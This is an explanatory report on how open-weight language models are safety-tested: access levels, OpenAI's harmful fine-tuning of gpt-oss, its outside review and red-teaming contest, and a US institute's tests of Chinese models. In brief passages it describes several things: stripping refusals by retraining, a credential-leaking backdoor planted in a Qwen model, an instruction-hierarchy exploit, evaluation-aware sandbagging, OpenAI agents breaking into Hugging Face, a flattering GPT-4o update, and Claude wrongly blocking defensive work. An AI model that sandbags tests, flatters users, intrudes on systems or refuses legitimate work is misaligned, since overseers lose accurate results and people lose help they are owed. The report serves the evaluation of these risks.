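# Who takes part in AI safety evaluation when model weights are open, and what each group can verify

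## Open weights, safety tests and the groups that run them

A language model consists of a short program and a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly make small adjustments to the weights until the model predicts text well. Together with the architecture (the fixed sequence of calculations that an input goes through), the weights determine the model's output. Most people use a model by typing into a website, and a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs the model on its own servers and sends back the answer. Other developers publish the weights, so that anyone can download the model, run it, inspect it and change it. A model released this way is called open-weight, and one whose developer keeps the weights private is called closed.

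AI safety evaluation tests whether a model can do dangerous things, such as helping someone break into a computer network, and whether the measures against harmful use hold up. Outsiders need the company's permission to test a closed model thoroughly, but anyone can test an open-weight model without asking. This matters more now that open models are close behind closed ones. The second Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with over 100 contributors, puts the lag at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. But large open models still need expensive machines, and much of what people want to know about a model is not in its weights.

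### What a release contains

Developers who publish a model's weights can also publish the code that runs it, the code that trained it, the training data, and documentation, usually a "model card" that describes the model and reports test results. They attach a licence as well. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described openness in an early explainer as a spectrum that depends on these extras, with published weights as the minimum. A fully open model includes its training data and training code as well as its weights, while the developer of an open-weight model may keep the data and training code secret.

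Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched on July 16, 2026, is open-weight but not fully open. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, describes the architecture in detail, down to the number of layers, and puts the model under the company's own licence. NVIDIA's page for K3 lists the amount of text and image training data as "Undisclosed", along with how Moonshot collected and labelled the data. News reports often call such models "open source", and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* applies both terms to Kimi, though "open source" is accurate only in a loose sense. Olmo, from the American institute Ai2, is a fully open family, but its models are mostly smaller, according to The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models.

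Testers can conclude less about a model when they don't have its training data. As CSET pointed out, training data can help explain a model's outputs, and anyone who wants to reproduce the model needs nearly every component. If Moonshot's K3 does well on a chemistry exam, someone who has downloaded the weights can repeat the exam but still not know whether the training data included the answers.

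### What a tester gets to see

Evaluators classify access to a model by how much of its internals they can reach. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access, and treats information about the model and time to test it separately. The table adds what downloading the weights provides.

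| Access | What the tester can do | Does a download provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs, nothing more | Yes |
| Grey-box | Also read some internal values, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word | Yes |
| White-box | Read and alter the weights and the activations (the intermediate values behind an answer), and train the model further | Yes |
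| Data and documents | Study training data, internal test results and descriptions of safeguards | Only what the developer chose to publish |
| Staff and records | Interview employees, read governance records, see how the company uses its computing power | No |

Testers with more access to a model have to guess less. To estimate how often it gives a dangerous answer, a black-box tester has to ask many times and count. A grey-box tester can read the model's probabilities directly and gets a steadier estimate from fewer attempts. A white-box tester can also train the model further to find out whether it is able to do a task it refuses to do.

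Someone who has downloaded a model and has enough hardware has better access to the model itself than most invited evaluators of closed models. They also have no deadline, whereas Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, an evaluation group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The downloaded file does not change, so a second group can repeat the test on the same model a year later. With a closed model, that is possible only while the company keeps the old version running.

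Unless the developer gives outside testers early access, they can download the weights only once the model is released, which is too late for a bad result to stop the release.

The bottom two rows of the table matter because many safety claims concern a company's conduct. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that risk comes from digital systems, hardware and governance together, so tests of an isolated model can mislead. Under its proposal, auditors would see training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and would interview staff. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but the paper says the top two levels are not yet feasible. Downloading the weights does not get an auditor far up this scale, because the auditor can observe the model's behaviour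 directly but must still rely on the company's account of everything else.

### Five kinds of claim

Statements about a model's safety come in five kinds, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

*Capability* is what the model can do. Testers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, settings and extra training testers use to bring out an ability. Weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless, so a low score shows only that these testers got no more out of it with these methods. Scores can also be too high because of contamination, which occurs when the benchmark's tasks or answers were in the training data.

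*Safeguards* are measures against harmful use. Developers train some of them into the model, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests. Whoever hosts the model can add others around it, such as filters that block dangerous questions and answers. A hosted copy, which a company runs on its own servers and offers over the internet, may have both kinds. A downloaded copy is only sure to come with the trained-in safeguards, and the person who downloads it can change those. A good test result on the hosted copy is therefore weak evidence about the safety of the downloaded copy.

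*Identity* is whether a given copy is the model the developer released. Anyone who passes a copy along can alter it. In a joint paper quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA write: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." They propose a cryptographic signature, which lets the recipient confirm that the file matches the one the developer published. The security company ProjectDiscovery demonstrated such tampering by hiding a backdoor (a harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears) in a small Alibaba model, using a public dataset and one rented processor. When the trigger appeared, the altered model handed over project credentials. A person who uses a hosted copy cannot check a signature because they don't have the file.

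*Origin and training* covers where the model came from, what data went into it and what methods the developer used. Kimi K3's training is currently in dispute. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, by Shepard and Eastland, reports that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, wrote in July 2026 that the US government had evidence of improper distillation by Moonshot, meaning that it trained K3 on the outputs of American models. Downloading K3 does not give anyone the training records that bear most directly on the charge.

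*Effects in use* are the benefits and harms that result when people use the model. Testing the weights can't establish these effects, and releasing the weights makes them harder to observe. The host of a closed model can monitor its own service. CBS News, for example, describes how Anthropic found and banned accounts that were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. A developer can't monitor use this way when the model runs on private hardware. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of tracking spread, use and impact among the main obstacles to managing the risks of open models.

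### Who does the testing

Developers have the money, the hardware, the training records and the staff who remember what was tried. In principle, they can give evidence on all five kinds of claim, at least up to the day of release. They also have the most to lose from a bad result, and Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework".

Auditors bring independence and expertise in testing. Some are nonprofits, such as METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties, and want cooling-off periods for people who move between audit work and the industry. An auditor needs the company's cooperation to test a closed model. When the weights are open, the auditor can get them without the company's help, but still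 depends on the company for anything it has not released.

Two types of government body are involved, and news reports often confuse them. Government evaluators, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI, test models but cannot compel a developer to do anything. Regulators, such as the EU's AI Office, have legal power to demand information, order changes or impose fines. The difference is clearest on questions about a model's origin and training, where a regulator can demand documents that an evaluator has to request. However, a regulator may be entitled to a training record and lack the expert staff to interpret it.

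Civil society groups know what a particular harm looks like and where it turns up, but they rarely own much hardware. Child-protection organisations are the clearest example. They have reason to look at open models in particular because altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, as Casper and colleagues report.

Users contribute to safety evaluation through their numbers. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, when Casper and colleagues wrote. Even if few users test the model on purpose, together they try it in more situations than any laboratory could plan for. Some are downstream developers, people or firms that build on or modify someone else's model, and they have to care about its flaws because their own products inherit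 them. Users mostly lack a common method, so each complaint may describe a different set-up.

### What it takes to run the model

Testing Kimi K3 takes hardware as well as permission. Its model card lists 2.8 trillion weights, each stored in 4 bits (half a byte), so they take up 1.4 terabytes. NVIDIA's H200, a processor often used for this work, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill nearly all the memory of ten H200s.

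A tester needs at least ten such processors, and in practice more, because ten hold 1,410 GB, which leaves only 10 GB for the text the model is working on and the scaling factors that go with the 4-bit numbers. All of K3's weights have to be in memory, even though only 104 billion are active at a time. The model consists largely of 896 "experts", or blocks of weights, and uses only 16 of them for each piece of text, but the next piece may need a different 16. Thunder Compute, which rents out processors and so has an interest in the answer, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more for serving the model to the public. A tester with modest traffic needs fewer, though training the model further takes considerably more memory than only asking it questions.

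The usual way to reduce the memory a model needs is quantization, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision. Moonshot trained K3 to work at 4 bits, so most of that saving is already built in.

Small models need much less memory. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the Alibaba model in the backdoor experiment, has around seven billion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up about 3.5 GB, which fits easily in a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Stronger compression can shrink models further. *Tetra* (2026), a paper on one such method, gives sizes of 1.38, 2.76 and 5.04 GB for models of 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that compression can weaken a model's built-in protections while its performance on tasks stays intact. Safety results for a compressed model therefore apply only to that version, and testers should state which version they tested.

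Anyone is permitted to test K3, but perhaps only a few thousand organisations have the means. The rest can rent processors by the hour, if they have the money and skill, or pay for a hosted copy. A hosted copy gives them roughly the same black-box access as a closed model, and they may also doubt whether the host is running the released weights. The same costs also limit misuse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that only well-resourced actors can readily run and retrain the largest open models, which concentrates the danger among them. The Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, the developer of the open-weight GLM models.

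### Does openness help scrutiny?

The launch of K3 made an old argument over open weights urgent. The Trump administration weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On July 24 a group of technology companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Programmer Simon Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counts 235 signatories as of August 2, including NVIDIA, Amazon and OpenAI, which signed somewhat late.

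The signatories defend open models on safety grounds as well as commercial ones. They argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while open models let a broad community examine their behaviour, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards. Many of these companies sell chips, rent out servers or build products on free models, so they would gain from openness even if the safety argument were weak.

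Open weights have enabled some outside scrutiny of AI models. Casper and colleagues credit the open release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Charnock and colleagues drew on research with open-weight models to describe the more innovative kinds of access, because outsiders had been able to try them there. Defenders have also used open models. CBS News reported that Hugging Face used them for part of its investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the company in July 2026, because Claude's safeguards mistook the work for an attack and blocked it.

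One argument against open weights is that developers cannot recall them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not withdraw once people had copies. Another argument is that safeguards are easy to remove. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat, a model with 70 billion weights, for under $200 of computing, a result cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for versions that no longer refuse requests. A finding that the released model refuses dangerous requests may therefore not hold for modified copies.

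Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models and did not sign, holds a version of this view. He wrote on July 27 that he had never sought a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he fears that a capable model could help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while a defence would take years. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, later said more bluntly that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Mazin Gilbert of the Linux Foundation responded in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that when flaws are visible, people can also fix them.

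Gilbert's reply compares open models to open-source software. The comparison holds for finding flaws, since outsiders do find them in open models much as they do in open code. It doesn't hold for fixing them, which is harder in open models. Tse and colleagues point out that a fix to an open-weight model works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it, whereas the host of a closed model can change it for everyone at once. Software has this problem too, but most people who run old software would like the patch, while a person who has deliberately removed a model's safeguards would not.

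It is less clear how much harm this has caused. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and advised the government to build its capacity to monitor them. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* still takes a similar position and regards restrictions as the greater danger. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues, by contrast, that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. Both positions were easier to defend when open models were weaker. Bengio and colleagues now find that powerful open-weight models are implicated in many misuse incidents, though this does not show how many of those incidents a closed model would have prevented.

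There is little disagreement that open weights let more people check a model. People disagree about whether that checking does enough good to outweigh the other things people do with the weights, which depends partly on when the checking happens. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models the same month. For an open-weight model, someone would have to choose a group to receive the weights while the developer can still decide not to publish them. Amodei concedes that such testing would have to be global to be effective, and would need China's agreement.

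## OpenAI tests altered versions of its own gpt-oss models

In the summer of 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous other people could make it. The release was to include gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion weights and fits on a single processor with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which can run on a laptop. Developers of open models had usually estimated the danger by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that refusal rates describe only the released version, because an attacker can retrain the model until it stops refusing or gets better at something dangerous. The team, who all worked at OpenAI, therefore did the retraining themselves and measured the result.

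OpenAI asked whether an attacker could push gpt-oss-120b to "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking severe risks. In biology, a model counts as High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get without it, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would make open models as a group more dangerous, given that anyone could already download DeepSeek R1.

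OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the unaltered model was below High in all three areas the framework covers: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI made altered versions only for the first two. It considered the model far from High in self-improvement and thought a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

### Training the harmful versions

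OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for giving the kind of answer the trainer wants. Rewarding answers to unsafe requests brought the refusal rate close to zero, with little loss of ability elsewhere. OpenAI also trained the model to improve its skills in biology and cybersecurity. It used web browsing and expert material for biology, and capture-the-flag challenges for cybersecurity, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

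Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the altered versions with the same software used for OpenAI's own reasoning models. OpenAI kept these versions private and published only an outline of the method.

For comparison, the team also tested three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so if altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, it was presumably below High too. In the biology tests, the team used an unreleased version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to estimate what an attacker could get by evading o3's safeguards.

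### Results in biology and cybersecurity

The altered model beat human experts at writing about biological threats but not at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. The table combines results from the paper and the model card.

| Biology test | Task | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above experts, below o3, level with the open models |
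| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that people rarely write down | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answer | Between the two expert scores, close to o3 and Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published laboratory procedure | 42% (median) | Below experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in an unpublished procedure | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below experts and o3, above the open models |

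In the paper, altered gpt-oss is one point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge, while in the model card o3 leads on that test as well. The paper covers a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and the card covers the final one, which may explain the difference.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered gpt-oss model did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and manual attempts at misuse, and found the altered model less reliable than o3 overall.

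A score close to o3's is reassuring only if o3 itself was well below High. METR (2025), the nonprofit auditor, describes o3 as close to the threshold. In earlier tests, o3 beat the expert baseline in three of four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests troubleshooting of laboratory procedures, so much of the case for gpt-oss depends on that one skill. TroubleshootingBench strengthens the case somewhat, because it tests the same skill on material that is not online, and both models fall short of strong experts there too.

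The harmful training did little to improve the model's cybersecurity performance. On professional-level challenges, the altered model scored 3 points below o3 in the model card, and its gain over unaltered gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model, including o3, completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and dropping promising approaches too early.

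Wallace and colleagues also estimated that solving three quarters of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts per challenge. An attacker could make that many attempts while privately searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live network would probably expose the attacker.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that altered gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity. The team also found that the release might slightly increase what open models could do in biology, but not significantly advance it. The team had not retrained the rival models, so it probably underestimated their abilities, and the real gap may be smaller than measured.

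The answer to the second question also depended on timing. DeepSeek R1 was the main comparison until Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the work and caught up with altered gpt-oss on many tests. If each developer compares its model only with the latest open rival, each release can look harmless while open models as a group approach High. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and want developers to consider absolute risk as well as the difference a single release makes.

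### The outside review

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise its method. It gave them an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and a one-hour question session with the paper's authors. The reviewers also had results from o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had already put through the same kind of harmful training. METR's list of what it received includes transcripts from o4-mini, but not gpt-oss itself. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, METR got information about the model without access to it. SecureBio was able to test an altered version.

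OpenAI limited the review to recommending additional tests or better ways of bringing out dangerous abilities, which OpenAI had to be able to carry out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea or what attackers with more resources might achieve. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights, which others could build on.

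The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reports acting on 11. METR made 17 of the 22, and OpenAI counts nine of those as adopted. METR's own table adds up to eight, perhaps because METR treats one as only partly addressed. In response to the review, OpenAI added training data on faulty laboratory procedures, reran all the models on a corrected ProtocolQA after an earlier version had overstated their performance, and created TroubleshootingBench. It also reported more clearly whether a model had failed because it refused or because it lacked the ability.

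OpenAI declined three recommendations that reviewers had marked as urgent. One was to let the model make several attempts at each step of every test and keep the best. OpenAI had done this on some tests and expected little gain on the rest. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it is an imperfect measure of real laboratory work. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information, which is understandable given how much of the conclusion depends on it.

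The last proposal was to measure how much an open model adds for someone who already uses a closed one, by having the open model answer the questions the closed one refuses. OpenAI replied that the comparison would show little because closed models rarely refuse the test questions, most of which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. That is a fair reason not to run it on these tests, but a closed model is much more likely to refuse a real request for help with a weapon, which is when an attacker would most want an open model.

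METR's main remaining objection is that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for the High threshold. OpenAI described the decision as holistic. When METR pressed the point, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or its reasons for choosing them. METR could therefore judge how hard OpenAI had tried to bring out the model's abilities, but could not check the final decision against a stated standard.

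METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one. METR made the edit and says its conclusions did not change.

### The public contest

On August 5, 2025, the day it released the weights, OpenAI opened a red-teaming contest, in which people look for weaknesses by acting as an attacker would. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, was the host and that the prize fund was $500,000. Turkmenportal listed ten equal prizes of $50,000. Teams of up to five had 21 days to enter. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports over 5,900 participants, with more than 600 in the ranking. MCML is a Munich research centre, and one of its junior members led a team into the top 20.

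The contest asked for new flaws in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model, as released. Its results therefore provide little evidence about the worst case for gpt-oss-120b, especially since OpenAI had already shown that retraining removes almost all refusals. They are more useful to developers who build gpt-oss into a product and rely on the safeguards trained into the model.

Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes an entry by two outsiders, Charles Ye and a teammate, who got around the model's rules for ranking instructions by exploiting its confusion between the user's text and its own reasoning. To find out why this worked, they trained a classifier on the model's activations, which requires the white-box access that open weights give. The classifier labelled the inserted text as the model's own reasoning. Durner adds that the weakness also turned up in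 o4-mini, a closed model.

Durner took part and received an honorable mention. In *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* he quotes the judges' praise for his work on "evaluation-aware sandbagging" (a model performing worse because the prompt looks like a test). If the effect is common, it could make test scores misleading, including those from a developer's own tests. Holistic AI, one of the ten winners, sells software for governing whole systems of AI agents and the models inside them, and it concluded that companies need to govern both.

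Entrants had to make their findings public enough for others to examine. According to *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, an overview of the rules, each team had to submit a written account and reproducible reports of up to five issues, and upload its findings as datasets. Durner later published his prompts, random seeds and code, and corrected a chart in his entry that showed an effect in the wrong direction because of a wrong baseline. Outsiders would struggle to find a mistake like that in OpenAI's own tests, because the altered models and part of the data are private.

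### What outsiders can repeat

OpenAI ran one comparison that outsiders could not, because it required o4-mini's weights and knowledge of both models' training data. Before training gpt-oss, staff had filtered out hazardous biology texts and cut several biology datasets by about half. To see whether this had made the model less capable in biology, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, which is about as good at general tasks but whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. They trained both models to stop refusing. Gpt-oss then did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the reduction seemed to have made no substantial difference.

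Casper and colleagues contrast this result with other studies in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks. They suggest that success may depend on how the developer filters the data. Developers rarely report in model cards how much data they removed, so outsiders cannot easily work out why OpenAI's filter had so little effect.

Outsiders can retrain gpt-oss-120b and run the public tests, but they cannot reproduce OpenAI's work exactly because OpenAI has not released the altered weights, its internal training data, the tacit knowledge questions or the version of o3 that does not refuse. A fresh attempt with different data and methods would be more informative than an exact copy, because it could uncover abilities that OpenAI failed to bring out. SecureBio tested a model that OpenAI had trained, so it would probably have missed those abilities too.

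### How far the worst case holds

OpenAI argues that few attackers could match its software, staff and budget, so if gpt-oss stays below High after OpenAI has tried to make it dangerous, it should stay below High when others try. This argument was reasonable for most attackers in August 2025, and some of the results support it. In cybersecurity, none of the extra methods the team tried added more than four percentage points. In biology, having the model answer repeatedly and taking the most common answer did not help.

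The team also lists reasons why it may not have brought out the model's maximum capability. The tools were basic, the training sets were small, and the cybersecurity set had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The team did not try putting the filtered-out biology texts back, although it thinks this might have helped more than reinforcement learning did. In the model card, OpenAI describes the capture-the-flag results as likely lower bounds on what the model can do, so they cannot serve as a firm upper limit on the danger.

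The result also becomes less reliable over time, because training methods, tools and available data improve while the weights of gpt-oss stay the same. Someone would have to repeat the tests to know whether the conclusion still holds. An attacker in 2026 would probably start from a stronger open model, such as Kimi K3, rather than from gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues expected this kind of progress and warned that even small open models might reach High if capabilities kept growing at the same rate.

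### Whether other developers publish such tests

Tests like OpenAI's were rare in 2025. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October of that year, one per organisation. Only OpenAI reported testing versions altered for harmful uses. The documentation for the other nine, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5, did not mention such tests. Some of these developers may have run tests without reporting them, but outsiders cannot examine or build on unpublished tests.

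The survey stops before the 2026 releases, so it does not show whether OpenAI, Meta or Mistral have published comparable tests for newer open models. In 2026, Z.AI delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, while some other models came out with no safety report. To match the gpt-oss work, a developer would have to retrain its model to be harmful before release, describe the attacker it assumed and publish the results. It could improve on that work by also publishing the score that would have stopped the release, which OpenAI had not done when METR wrote its account in October 2025.

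## A US government institute downloads and tests DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

In 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in the summer. CAISI is a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It worked from files that anyone could download, whereas OpenAI had tested gpt-oss before release using training software and data that nobody else had.

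President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes CAISI's first such report, on three older DeepSeek models. The 2026 evaluations mainly concern capability, though the one on GLM-5.2 also covers safeguards.

### How CAISI runs a downloaded model

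CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the procedure for both models. Staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers with each developer's recommended settings, including how much text the model can handle at once, how random its answers are and how long it reasons. For the mathematics tests, they added a prompt from Z.ai asking the model to explain its answer, state it exactly and give a confidence level. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without that prompt.

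CAISI chose the FP8 version of GLM-5.2 over the FP16 version because Z.ai seems to serve FP8 to its customers. FP8 is a quantized version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, so it needs half the memory.

Next, CAISI reproduced some of the developers' scores. For GLM-5.2 it used GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. For V4 Pro it used only GPQA-Diamond. A mistake in the set-up would probably have lowered the scores, so a match suggests that the model was running properly and that quantization had done little harm. But because these tests are question-and-answer exams, they might not reveal a fault that appears only during long periods of tool use, and they cannot show whether quantization has weakened the model's refusals.

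CAISI then ran its main tests, some public and some held-out. For tasks that required tools, it gave every model the same agent software, from the Inspect testing package, and a fixed budget of tokens (the word fragments models read and write). This makes the comparison fair, although a model might do better with software its developer had designed for it. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of setup choices like these.

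CAISI ran the models on its own servers, so its results apply most directly to organisations that run the models themselves. It warns that the copies hosted by DeepSeek, Z.ai and other companies, which it did not test, may give different results, especially on security and safeguards, where a host's own filters could change the outcome. Using its own servers also let CAISI avoid showing its private test questions to the Chinese developers. To test OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models, it had to send the questions to a cloud service.

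### DeepSeek V4 Pro on DeepSeek's tests and on CAISI's

CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of V4 Pro on May 1. DeepSeek's own results put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

The two estimates differ mainly because they use different tests. V4 Pro was roughly on par with the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but fell well behind on three that DeepSeek had not reported. One was PortBench, a held-out test that CAISI built, in which the model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The others were ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, and CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hard capture-the-flag challenges.

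The table gives scores from CAISI's two evaluations, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Skill | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (held-out) | Software engineering | 43.8 | 41.7 | 78.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46 | No score | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32 (estimate) | 39.3 | 70.5 |
| ExploitBench | Cybersecurity | No score | 21.4 | 40.7 |
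| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 73.6 | 75.3 | 81.0 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 73.5 | 74.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90.4 | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 |

Contamination could explain part of the gap between V4 Pro's public and private results, but probably not all of it. V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, although CAISI ran only some of the challenges and estimated the rest. DeepSeek may also have reported the tests on which its model looked best. The tests are also different kinds of task, since GPQA-Diamond requires one correct answer to each question, while PortBench requires a long series of correct steps.

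### How CAISI turns scores into months

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, then estimates how able every student is and how hard every question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability p that the model succeeds is

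p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. It rises towards 100% as ability exceeds difficulty and falls towards zero as ability drops below it. CAISI then converts ability to a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1.

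V4 Pro has a rating of 800 and GPT-5.5 has 1260, a gap of 460 points. Take a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving:

- The gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), which is about 14.1.
- GPT-5.5 therefore has odds of 14.1 on the same task.
- Its chance of success is 14.1 / (1 + 14.1), or about 93%.

Each rating has a margin of error of 28 points. Even if both are off by that much in opposite directions, the result stays between 91% and 95%. By the same calculation, Opus 4.6, at 999 points, has about three times V4 Pro's odds on any given task, although the two scored about the same in DeepSeek's own results.

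The 93% applies to a single task of that difficulty. A whole benchmark mixes easy tasks that both models solve with hard ones that both fail, so average scores usually differ by less. The formula also gives each model one ability level for all subjects, although V4 Pro nearly matches GPT-5.5 in mathematics and trails far behind it in software engineering. CAISI gave the five subject areas equal weight, and different weights would have produced a different rating.

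CAISI estimated the lag in months by plotting the ratings of leading American and Chinese models against their release dates and drawing a trend line for each country. The Chinese line runs about eight months behind the American one, which means American developers had a model of V4 Pro's general ability about eight months earlier. This does not mean that a Chinese developer will match GPT-5.5 eight months after its release.

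### GLM-5.2's abilities and refusals

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025.

The lag may not have shrunk from eight months to six, because CAISI had changed the tests. It left ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, out of the calculation for GLM-5.2 and added ExploitBench. The two models scored within about two points of each other on most of the tests they both took, and GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro on PortBench. GLM-5.2's clearest lead was in cybersecurity, where V4 Pro's score was partly an estimate.

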